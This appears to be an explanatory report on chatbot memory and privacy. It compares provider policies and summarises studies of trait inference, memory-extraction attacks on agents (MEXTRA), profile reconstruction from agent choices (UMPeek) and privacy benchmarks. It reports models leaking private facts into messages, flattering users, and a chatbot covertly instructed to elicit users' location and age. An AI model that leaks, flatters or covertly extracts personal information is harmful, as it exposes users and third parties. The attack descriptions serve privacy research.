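| What the user can read | A summary that may omit details | A list of everything remembered, by topic |
| Health, religion and similar topics | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Stay out unless the user opts in |
| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Memories made from it remain |
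| Way to chat without memory | Temporary chat, set to "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat, or memory switched off for that chat |

Providers differ most clearly in how they treat sensitive topics. By default, Claude does not store details such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity in memory. Users can opt in, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves such information. If they later turn the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries. Anthropic also excludes some information even when a user asks Claude to remember it, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers. OpenAI describes no equivalent setting on its help page and warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT."

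Anthropic's default should reduce what ends up in a profile, but its page doesn't say how often Claude saves something it shouldn't. Those figures would be useful, given the special-category entries in ChatGPT. The default also covers only memory. If the woman with epilepsy in the earlier example pays for Claude and leaves sensitive topics off, her diagnosis should stay out of memory, but the conversation about her medicine remains in her chat history. Claude can search that history when she asks about an earlier discussion, and this feature is on by default for paying users.

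If she deletes the conversation, Claude can no longer find it there. If she had opted in to sensitive topics, though, the memory made from the conversation would remain, and she would have to delete it separately, as in ChatGPT. Many people probably don't realise that deleting a conversation in either product can leave such memories behind.

The off switches also differ in what they erase. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing entries, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. In ChatGPT, turning off "Reference chat history" schedules information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days but leaves saved memories in place. Choosing "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the memory summary shows. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context from a user's history in rare, high-risk situations, which it treats as a safety measure separate from personalisation.

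An inbox connected to a chatbot contains information about many people besides its owner. Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops future access, but past conversations that used the emails remain. Anthropic is more restrictive with bank data. Once a chat has used accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature, Claude is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later.

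ChatGPT can also use memory to write better web searches. OpenAI gives the example of adding a user's location or dietary preferences to a restaurant search. This is sensible, but it can share remembered facts with a search service. A user who types only "dinner nearby" may not realise that the query could include her diet.

Google's Gemini also has a memory feature. Of the three companies, Google is the most direct about the risk that an employee or contractor may read sensitive information users type into a chatbot.

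### Training and human review

Training on a user's conversations can affect what everybody sees, unlike memory, which affects only what that user sees. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood between February 1 and 23, 2026, and found that all five trained on consumers' chats by default. It cites a 2025 analysis by Jennifer King and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about six American developers.

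OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on March 13. By October 2026, the memory help page also covered "remembered information", so the notes ChatGPT keeps about someone can be used for training too. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces.

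Christakis found that with at least two of the five providers, a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode the user's training opt-out for the entire conversation without telling them. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24, describes using content for training if training is enabled "or if you provide feedback". A user who has opted out may therefore still submit a very private conversation for training by clicking thumbs-down on bad medical advice.

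Temporary modes offer stronger protection. OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models. If a user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's usual settings. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the company does not train on incognito chats either. Anthropic still keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep them longer.

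All five providers also reserved the right to have humans review conversations, but only Gemini warned users about it in the interface. Google told them not to enter confidential information or anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", although people often bring such questions to chatbots. A warning is probably more useful where people type than in a privacy policy. Christakis compared the providers' documents and interfaces but didn't audit their internal practices, so his findings show what providers allow themselves to do, not how often anyone reads a chat.

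Review and training can also extend how long a company keeps a conversation. Christakis reports that providers could keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user had deleted them, and safety scores for up to seven years. One provider stored chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agreed to training, although the user could still shorten this by deleting the chat. A user who agrees to training could easily overlook that she has also agreed to much longer storage.

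### Advertising

Of the five providers, only OpenAI was putting ads in its chatbot in February 2026. It began testing them in the United States on February 9 with adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, and has since extended the test to other regions. The other providers presented their chatbots as free of ads, though Christakis thinks this may not last.

When the test began, personalised ads were on by default. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, explains what the system takes into account when it chooses an ad:

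- **With personalisation off:** the current conversation, and basic context such as the user's general location and language.
- **With personalisation on:** also how she has responded to earlier ads and, if the relevant settings are on, her past chats and memories.

The memories that ChatGPT creates to improve its answers can therefore also help to select ads. Users can stop this without giving up memory by turning off "Past chats and memory" in the ad settings. Ads still appear when personalisation is off. To remove them, a user on the Free plan has to either accept lower usage limits and fewer features or pay for a higher plan. Temporary chats have no ads on any plan.

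OpenAI does not give advertisers access to chats or memories. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and any messages that a user chooses to send them directly. However, OpenAI itself still analyses a user's history for a purpose unrelated to answering her questions. In terms of contextual integrity, this is a new use of the information by the same recipient.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule concerns where ads appear. Suppose a user once told ChatGPT that she has type 1 diabetes and now asks it to plan a hiking trip. That conversation can carry an ad because it isn't about health, and OpenAI's help page does not explain whether her remembered diabetes could influence which snack or insurance ad she sees. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version of May 18, states that the company does not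 process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", but OpenAI would not need to infer her diabetes, because she stated it.

The May policy also allows OpenAI to receive data from advertisers, including what a user has bought from them, to measure and improve how well its ads work. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stated this explicitly in the April 30 version, and that it had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. A target of that size gives the company a strong reason to make its ads more relevant, and detailed knowledge of users is one way to do so.

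In Europe, OpenAI's August 2026 policy is to ask Free and Go users for consent before personalising ads. Those who refuse can get generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised ads were still unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland in October 2026. Companies' policies do not settle whether they may lawfully reuse chats in these ways.

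### What OpenAI keeps and who else can receive it

Memory is only a small part of what a provider holds. OpenAI's policies of May and August 2026 also list prompts, uploaded files, payment details, IP addresses, device identifiers, and when and how people use the service. If a user connects her phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads information from her address book, including details of people who have never used ChatGPT. Switching off memory does not stop any of this collection.

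After a user deletes a chat or a memory, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. It can keep the data longer to deal with fraud or security issues, or to meet legal duties such as a subpoena. While the user allowed training, OpenAI may also have prepared a version for training by removing identifying details and separating it from the user's account. Deleting the chat or memory does not remove that version.

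All five providers in Christakis's comparison promised in some form not to sell user data, and he regards those promises as genuine. Providers can still share a good deal of data without breaking them. OpenAI discloses data to companies that host its services, process payments, provide customer support and run searches, and these companies have to follow its instructions. Its US policy also allows it to share "limited information" with marketing partners that do not have to follow its instructions. OpenAI says it does this to promote its own products on other companies' sites and apps. Its European policy of August 2026 does not list marketing partners as recipients.

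OpenAI may also share data with authorities, other companies in its industry or other third parties. It can do so in response to a legal demand, or if it determines "in our sole discretion" that its terms have been violated, which gives it considerable freedom to decide when to share conversations.

For many users, an employer is a more immediate concern than the police. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to access what its members type. Anthropic does not let the owners of a company account view or edit an individual's memories in Claude, but it includes memory entries in standard exports of conversation history. Owners can also export members' incognito chats, which never appear in the member's own history. An employer could therefore read an incognito chat in which an employee used her work account to ask about a job elsewhere.

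## How can a user profile expose the person it describes?

A user's private information can be exposed when someone reads her chats, for example after her employer exports them. It can also leak without anyone getting into her account. A model may infer it from something she wrote. An outsider may get an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as search or email) to reveal its stored records, or may infer what information the agent has about her from the choices it makes on her behalf. Even without an attacker, the assistant may include a private fact in a message where it doesn't belong.

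### Inferring traits from ordinary text

People often give away facts about themselves without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that language models can infer such facts. In one example, a commuter complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", without naming the city. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly inferred that it was Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this kind of turn.

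For the main experiment, the researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 real Reddit users. They read the comments and labelled whichever of eight traits they could find: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked each for three guesses per trait. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% for location, which it had to name without a list of options.

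The savings in money and time may matter more than the accuracy. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, and the models needed roughly 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time. A patient investigator could always do this to one person, but a language model makes it affordable to do to everyone on a forum.

The inferred traits can then help identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite an estimate that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population. A stalker who had inferred some of these from an anonymous account could compare them with public records, such as voter lists, and connect the account's posts about depression to a named person. A chatbot company usually has the user's name already, so inference adds facts to the profile it holds, as it did for some of the memories that ChatGPT saved.

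After the researchers used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove places, names, dates, ages and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool worked best on traits that the commenters had more or less stated, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. On the traits that humans had found hardest to infer, it fell only from 69% to 62%, since the clues were often in regional slang or local habits. The models' safeguards did little to prevent these inferences. Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and OpenAI's and Meta's refused none.

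A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal facts. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 on both sides. One copy chatted in a friendly way, with a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived and their age and sex. The other played 20 invented users, instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test real people, who might be more guarded than the simulated users or much less so.

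The 85.5% figure is based on about 11 comments per person, from forums the researchers chose because personal details were likely to come up, so it is not the chance that a single message will give someone away. The labels were also human judgements, so the score measures agreement with careful readers, and a mistake they share with the model could count as a success. However, accuracy in the study rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model would probably do at least as well as GPT-4 on the same comments.

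### Getting an agent to reveal its memory

Many agents keep records of past tasks and look up similar ones when a new request arrives, so they can reuse an approach that worked. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether an outsider could obtain these records just by typing requests. The attack, MEXTRA, is designed to make the agent output the records it has looked up instead of doing the task.

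The researchers tested the attack on two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. One answered clinicians' questions about hospital records, and the other shopped online. With 30 requests, the attack recovered 50 past queries from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. A clinician who asks what treatment to recommend usually has to describe the patient's condition, so a leaked query can expose a patient who has never used the agent.

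Each request can reveal only the records that the agent looks up for it, which puts a limit on the damage:

records revealed ≤ n × k

Here n is the number of requests and k is the number of records the agent looks up for each one. The limit was 30 × 4 = 120 records for the hospital agent and 30 × 3 = 90 for the shopping agent. The attack obtained far fewer, mainly because different requests often retrieved the same records. The hospital agent looked up only 55 different records in total and the shopping agent only 27, and the attack obtained nearly all of them.

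The design of the search therefore strongly affects how many queries leak. The hospital agent compared queries by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. When it compared meanings instead, using one common embedding model, the number of leaked queries fell from 50 to 20. A larger memory leaked more queries but a smaller share of them. With edit distance, the hospital agent leaked 31 queries out of 50, and 59 out of 500.

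Neither agent in this experiment separated one user's records from another's, which is the experiment's main limitation. A company might well set up a shared workplace agent this way, but consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT keep a separate memory for each user, so a stranger using his own account should not be able to retrieve someone else's records. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines the harder case of attacking an agent that uses outside tools and isolates each user's memory. Its attack scenarios range from frequent triggers to a single trigger with no continuing conversation to exploit. Separate memories should block attacks like MEXTRA, but they offer less protection if hostile material reaches the agent while it is working for the victim.

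### Reconstructing a profile from an agent's choices

An agent's behaviour may reveal what is in a user's record even if the agent never discloses the record itself. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider. The attacker sends ordinary requests, never asks about the user's profile, and sees only the agent's answers and visible actions.

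The attacker chooses a request x, sees the agent's response M(x, p) and infers p, the description of the user. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests only vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the agent may have had some other reason. If the agent also picks a vegetarian menu when later asked to arrange catering, the first explanation becomes more likely, whereas a meat-heavy menu would make it less likely. Li and colleagues' method, UMPeek, automates this reasoning. It picks follow-up requests that can distinguish between competing explanations, and it accepts a claim about the user only if the agent's choices support it and none contradict it.

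They scored the result with F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Attacks are scored on precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the attacker finds. A perfect score is 1. UMPeek scored 0.619 across nearly 49,000 test cases, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. All the tests used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with three memory systems.

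On a smaller set of cases, the agent's first answer alone was almost useless to the attacker, with a score of 0.003. UMPeek reached 0.651 with about 15 follow-up requests, while a fixed list of about the same length reached only 0.281. The risk therefore seems to come mostly from repeated questioning by an attacker who chooses the questions well.

The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, although less well. With at most three requests per fact, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. The test covered only 20 facts per service, and on Google's service the margins of error overlapped with those of other attacks. Li and colleagues first checked that the service had retained each fact, so the score does not measure how often these services keep what users tell them.

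They fed these services synthetic histories and chose tasks in which personal information could affect the answer. Many real requests would probably reveal less to an attacker, but some could still be harmful. Suppose the woman with epilepsy from the earlier example lets an agent arrange her work travel. It never books a hire car, even where there is no convenient train, and it avoids overnight flights. A travel company that handles enough of her trips might guess that she has a medical condition without seeing the word "epilepsy".

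This kind of exposure is hard to prevent because the choices that expose the user are also the useful ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the defence that reduced recovery most on average also withheld some of the personalised choices the tasks needed.

### When the assistant misplaces a private fact

A chatbot with memory can also expose a user while helping her with a task. Suppose it remembers that she is getting divorced. If it mentions the divorce in an email to her landlord and she sends the email, he learns something she never meant to tell him, which is a breach of contextual integrity. If it mentions the divorce when she asks for a soup recipe, the remark is irrelevant and perhaps upsetting, but nobody else learns about it. If it remembers that she blames her husband for everything and therefore agrees that he is at fault, its flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can distort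 her judgement without revealing anything about her.

Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) for all three problems, but their failure rates measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

#### Disclosure to other people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reveal facts about a user in messages where they don't belong. The study used 10 synthetic people, each with about 147 facts covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. Eight models received all of a person's facts as memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a hospital. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. Some messages included inappropriate facts. One to a landlord about lease terms mentioned a suspended nursing licence,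 and one to a company's benefits coordinator gave the case number of a divorce.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

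GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more of the necessary information than any other model. The models often shared information on the right subject but included too much of it. For example, when GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included most of the financial facts the office needed and some the office didn't need.

The leak percentages are easy to misread. Each model wrote five versions of every message, and a fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in any version of any message where it was inappropriate. If a fact has the same probability p of leaking into each message, independently of the others, its chance of leaking at least once in n messages is:

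1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking private information, the chance of at least one leak over 200 messages is about 18%. GPT-5's leaks accumulated in a similar way, from 0.1% of the facts after one task to 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers counted all five versions. A user might therefore see dozens of harmless drafts before one contained something she would regret sending.

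Some features of the test probably made leaks more likely. The models' instructions included a line from ChatGPT's memory template saying that the memories "should be considered" when constructing a response. The profiles were also unusually eventful, with about 84 facts that were inappropriate to share in an average task. The real ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study had only about 32 saved memories each, many of them harmless. In a separate experiment with GPT-5, leaks rose steadily as Mireshghallah and colleagues added inappropriate facts, which suggests that people with shorter, less eventful profiles face a lower risk.

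Another weakness is that GPT-5, one of the tested models, also labelled which facts were inappropriate. To limit disputes, Mireshghallah and colleagues had it label each fact from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They counted a fact as leaked only if the message stated it in full, so hints were not counted.

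Further training can increase or reduce leaks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at selecting which memories belong in a message, so details of an inheritance dispute may end up in a visa application. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training aimed at contextual integrity kept a small Qwen model's leaks below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training.

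*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adds a hostile questioner, which *CIMemories* lacks, so it is partly a test of extraction. Its synthetic dataset covers four communities with 48 people and almost 32,000 documents, including emails, chats and purchase histories. The documents contain hidden secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. An assistant with access to one person's documents answered on that person's behalf, while another model played an acquaintance and tried for up to ten rounds to extract a secret.

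Five language models revealed secrets to the wrong people in an average of 15.8% of conversations. Direct questions exposed the secret 16.3% of the time, and gradually steering the conversation towards the subject exposed it 15.3% of the time. For instance, a chat about 1980s music might lead a model to reveal a surprise party with a 1980s theme.

An instruction to protect secrets reduced the average leak rate to 5.1%, although one model, Kimi-K2, leaked slightly more under direct questioning. The instruction also made the assistants less likely to withhold secrets from people allowed to know them. It had almost no effect on the document search, which still fetched a secret in about 62% of turns with unauthorised people, so the model had to avoid revealing information already in its context window.

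Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosures, not hints. Their assistants also imitated the user in conversations with others, which is riskier than answering the user's own questions, so the 15.8% is little evidence of the risk in an ordinary chat. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder problem, whether models writing to third parties apply remembered preferences where social or institutional norms make them inappropriate. For example, a user who enjoys jokes in her chats probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office.

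#### Irrelevance and flattery in the user's own chats

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how memories affect the answers that users themselves receive. They gave 18 models lists of synthetic memories, about ten on average, followed by a question. They used 200 cases to test whether a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life intruded on the answer, another 200 to test whether a stored belief or trait made the model flatter the user, and 100 to test whether the model used relevant memories.

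The median model failed 53% of the tests for irrelevant use of memories and 97.8% of those for flattery, but only 16.5% of those where memory was useful. Failure rates for irrelevant use ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. GPT-5.2 also had the lowest failure rate for flattery, at 59%, while three models failed all of those tests. Models were especially likely to bring memories about education and formative experiences into answers to health questions.

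These figures don't estimate how often chatbots go wrong in daily use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made models outside the search fail. In the tests for irrelevance and flattery, they asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. Their control tests give better evidence that memory contributes to the problem. When they randomly swapped memories between cases, failures from irrelevant use of memories fell by a factor of two to twelve. Switching memory off also substantially reduced flattery, though some remained.

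Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish their work from tests of privacy disclosure. A high score for irrelevant use means that a model misapplied personal information about a user while talking to that user. The user may still object, especially if the information is a diagnosis or someone else can see the screen, but the score does not by itself show that the model revealed secrets.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, investigated which part of a personalised system causes these problems. Their framework, PRISK, gives a model the same question in four ways: without personal information, with a profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, and with both. The profile lists ten traits, including the user's physical and mental health. Their scores, averaged across 13 models, are shown below, and higher scores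 are better.

| | No personal information | Profile only | Retrieved memories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal facts | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including the options useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Avoiding flattery | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

With both the profile and retrieved memories, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile caused most of the drop, particularly on irrelevant facts, probably because it was present for every question, whereas the software retrieved memories only for questions it classified as needing them. Results again varied widely between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant facts and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0.

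The middle row of the table shows a harm separate from privacy loss and flattery. When people asked for advice, the personalised answers left out useful options, and the omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. Users who don't know that their profile affected the answer have little reason to ask what is missing.

Wang and colleagues tested flattery partly with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the writer 67.5% of the time without a profile, and the rate rose 19.5 points with one. In a separate experiment, they reversed the preference recorded in the profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite view. An observer might be able to infer the user's preference from such an answer, as in UMPeek, but the experiment did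 not test this.

PRISK drew some profiles from real Reddit posts, but all of its memories were synthetic. The researchers deliberately included past conversations that were related to the question but not useful for answering it. They also kept only the Reddit profiles where they could find all ten traits, although real profiles usually have gaps. Other language models did most of the scoring. Six human annotators checked 102 of the results and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the harm.

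Mukhopadhyay and colleagues defend synthetic users by arguing that publishing real people's secrets for others to test would violate their privacy. Synthetic users also let researchers know exactly which facts a system holds. But language models generate these users' lives, and researchers choose what to include, so the tests are more useful for comparing systems and finding causes than for estimating how many real users have been harmed.

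### Exposure with and without a stored profile

Of these mechanisms, only inference can work on a single message with nothing stored. More text helps, but one unusual phrase can be enough to locate someone. MEXTRA needed stored records, though these were a log of past tasks, not a description of a person. Reconstructing a profile from an agent's choices usually takes several requests, and the information must continue to influence those choices.

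Misplaced use usually depends on memory too, and all five benchmarks gave the models stored information. It can also happen within one long conversation, for example if a user pastes in a medical letter and later asks for help with an email to her landlord. Starting a new chat with memory off would keep the letter out of the model's input, but the model could still infer things about her from the email she asks it to write.

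## What do users gain from being profiled, and what do they accept?

Measuring the benefit of a profile requires real people to judge a chatbot's answers without knowing which system has information about them. Two recent experiments did this and found that personalisation added little or nothing people could detect in general conversation. The risks of profiling are easier to justify when the right answer depends on a fact about the user, such as a peanut allergy or a stomach ulcer.

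### A blind comparison of four models

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues invited them back for PRISM-X, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them compared four models:

- **Individually tuned:** trained on the PRISM ratings, with a learned code for each person.
- **Pooled:** trained on the same ratings, but with no information about who had given them.
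- **Generic:** an ordinary small version of Llama, Meta's open model.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants had four sets of conversations, one each on any topic, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed an opening message, saw four answers side by side under labels such as "Model A", and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, although nobody had to pay.

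| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 |

Individual tuning beat pooled tuning by only 1.46 points, so pooled tuning, which does not adapt to individual users, achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the generic model. The difference was statistically significant, but participants' rankings of the two tuned models after the full conversations did not differ significantly.

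The pooled model's training data included the participants' own earlier ratings as well as everyone else's. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the model was therefore already partly adapted to the participants, because people who return to the same topics in the same style would get answers that suited them. A pooled model trained only on other people's ratings might have done slightly worse.

The prompted model's poor result is more surprising, because commercial chatbots also put information about users into the prompt. But Kirk and colleagues used small open models with 8 or 70 billion weights and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest commercial models. The kind of profile also seems to have mattered. The version with only demographic facts averaged 52 points, while the version that added a summary of preferences and past conversations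 averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Different participants rated the two versions, so this comparison is less exact than the others, but it suggests that age, gender and employment status do not predict well which answers people like.

#### Long answers and flattery

Part of the tuned models' advantage came from longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing an answer by 1.57, which would raise a 25% chance to about 34%. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model no longer did significantly worse than the generic one in choices and rankings. The pooled model's advantage shrank considerably, but the individually tuned model still clearly beat the generic one. That remaining advantage is the study's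 best evidence that the personal codes captured something about people's tastes besides a preference for long answers.

The tuned models also flattered people more. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on 10-point scales and rated the tuned models 0.50 points higher than the other two models for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. Participants gave higher ratings when models showed more of any of these traits. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after adjusting for length. If flattery caused those higher ratings, the extra flattery would explain about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25) of the tuned models' lead. In the longer conversations, more flattery from the model was also followed by more flattery from the user, and vice versa. A rating given after a few minutes therefore can't show whether the model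 would serve someone well over months of use.

Researchers usually test learned user codes on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Given a participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. It also ranked the two tuned models in the opposite order from the participants, so such simulations are probably too crude to detect an advantage as small as the one participants reported.

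### Five days of relationship advice

PRISM-X took participants about an hour, so people may still benefit more as a chatbot gets to know them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this over five days. Participants discussed a set topic about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The first chatbot kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life, habits and personality. The study was completed by 992 people.

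Participants rated the memory-based and questionnaire-based chatbots as much more personalised than the control, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively. But ratings of the chatbots' usefulness and competence, and of how close participants felt to them, were not detectably higher than for the control. All three ratings rose at similar rates in every group over the five days, so the increase seems to have come from repeated use.

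The trial could have missed a small benefit. Akbulut and colleagues designed it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, and fewer people finished than planned. They also assigned the topics, such as what someone values in a relationship, which may need less background than the problems people would have chosen themselves.

The effect of stored information is hard to isolate. Oddly, after the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. The memory-based chatbot had no memories on the first day, only instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions may have put people off.

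The most important result for privacy is tentative. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. Averaged over the five days, it was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. People in the memory group did not report deeper or more intimate conversations, so they may have told the chatbot more without noticing. The count is a rough measure of privacy loss, because three remarks about a friend's birthday would add more to it than one about an affair. If the effect is real, memory encourages users to reveal more information that can be added to their profiles.

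The paper's reported tests found no significant difference from the control group in how much people regretted sharing information or how creepy they found the chatbot. A figure caption nevertheless suggests that the questionnaire caused regret and that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy.

### Which answers people want personalised

Personalisation could help more with particular tasks than averages across general conversation show. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025 about 60 typical requests. Each person saw 20 requests and said, for each one, whether the chatbot should automatically adapt its answer using what it already knew or had inferred about the user.

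Two-thirds of people (66%) wanted the chatbot to use information it already had about them when answering "What should I make for dinner tonight?", and 63% wanted this for a question about how to discuss their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Only 21% wanted it for help with Python code. By subject, the figures ranged from 56.5% for travel to 29.7% for technology, with health at 41.1%.

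These preferences would be hard to turn into a general rule. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write instructions about when to personalise, 22% wanted no personalisation on work topics, while 9% wanted it only for work. Some instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

In a separate field study, 800 people pasted the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with personalisation switched on. For seven requests for recommendations, the researchers calculated:

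personalisation = 1 − average share of users who got each of the five most common recommendations

By this measure, the chatbots usually personalised more than people in the survey wanted. However, the measure may exaggerate how much the chatbots used information about the user, because it counts every unusual recommendation as personalised, including those caused by randomness in how a model picks words.

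Cuisines and dating apps were the exceptions, where people wanted more personalisation than they got. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. It also suggested Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. A wrong guess about someone's sexuality doesn't help them and could cause trouble if a relative sees the screen.

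A later version of the paper, *Personalization Double Binds*, examines who has most to gain or lose. Black participants worried more than White participants about generic answers (6.2 against 4.8 on a 10-point scale) and about stereotyped ones (6.4 against 3.6). Telling the chatbot about their background might make its answers less generic but more stereotyped. But the field study found few significant differences between the answers given to Black and White users, or to men and women, although both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women.

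### What people are willing to share

People generally prefer telling a chatbot what they like to having it infer their preferences. At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six methods of personalisation for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100 and passive ones 52.5. The most acceptable methods used stated preferences or ratings of answers, and the least acceptable used psychological characteristics or physical responses. Chat history fell in between, because people thought it useful but felt it gave them less control. These scores suggest lukewarm acceptance of passive methods more than outright rejection.

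Preferences that people state openly may also last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the descriptions still applied.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users what they would share in exchange for more personalised answers or a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The study measured willingness to share on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher scores mean greater willingness.

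| Type of data | For personalised answers | For a premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Data and apps on their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

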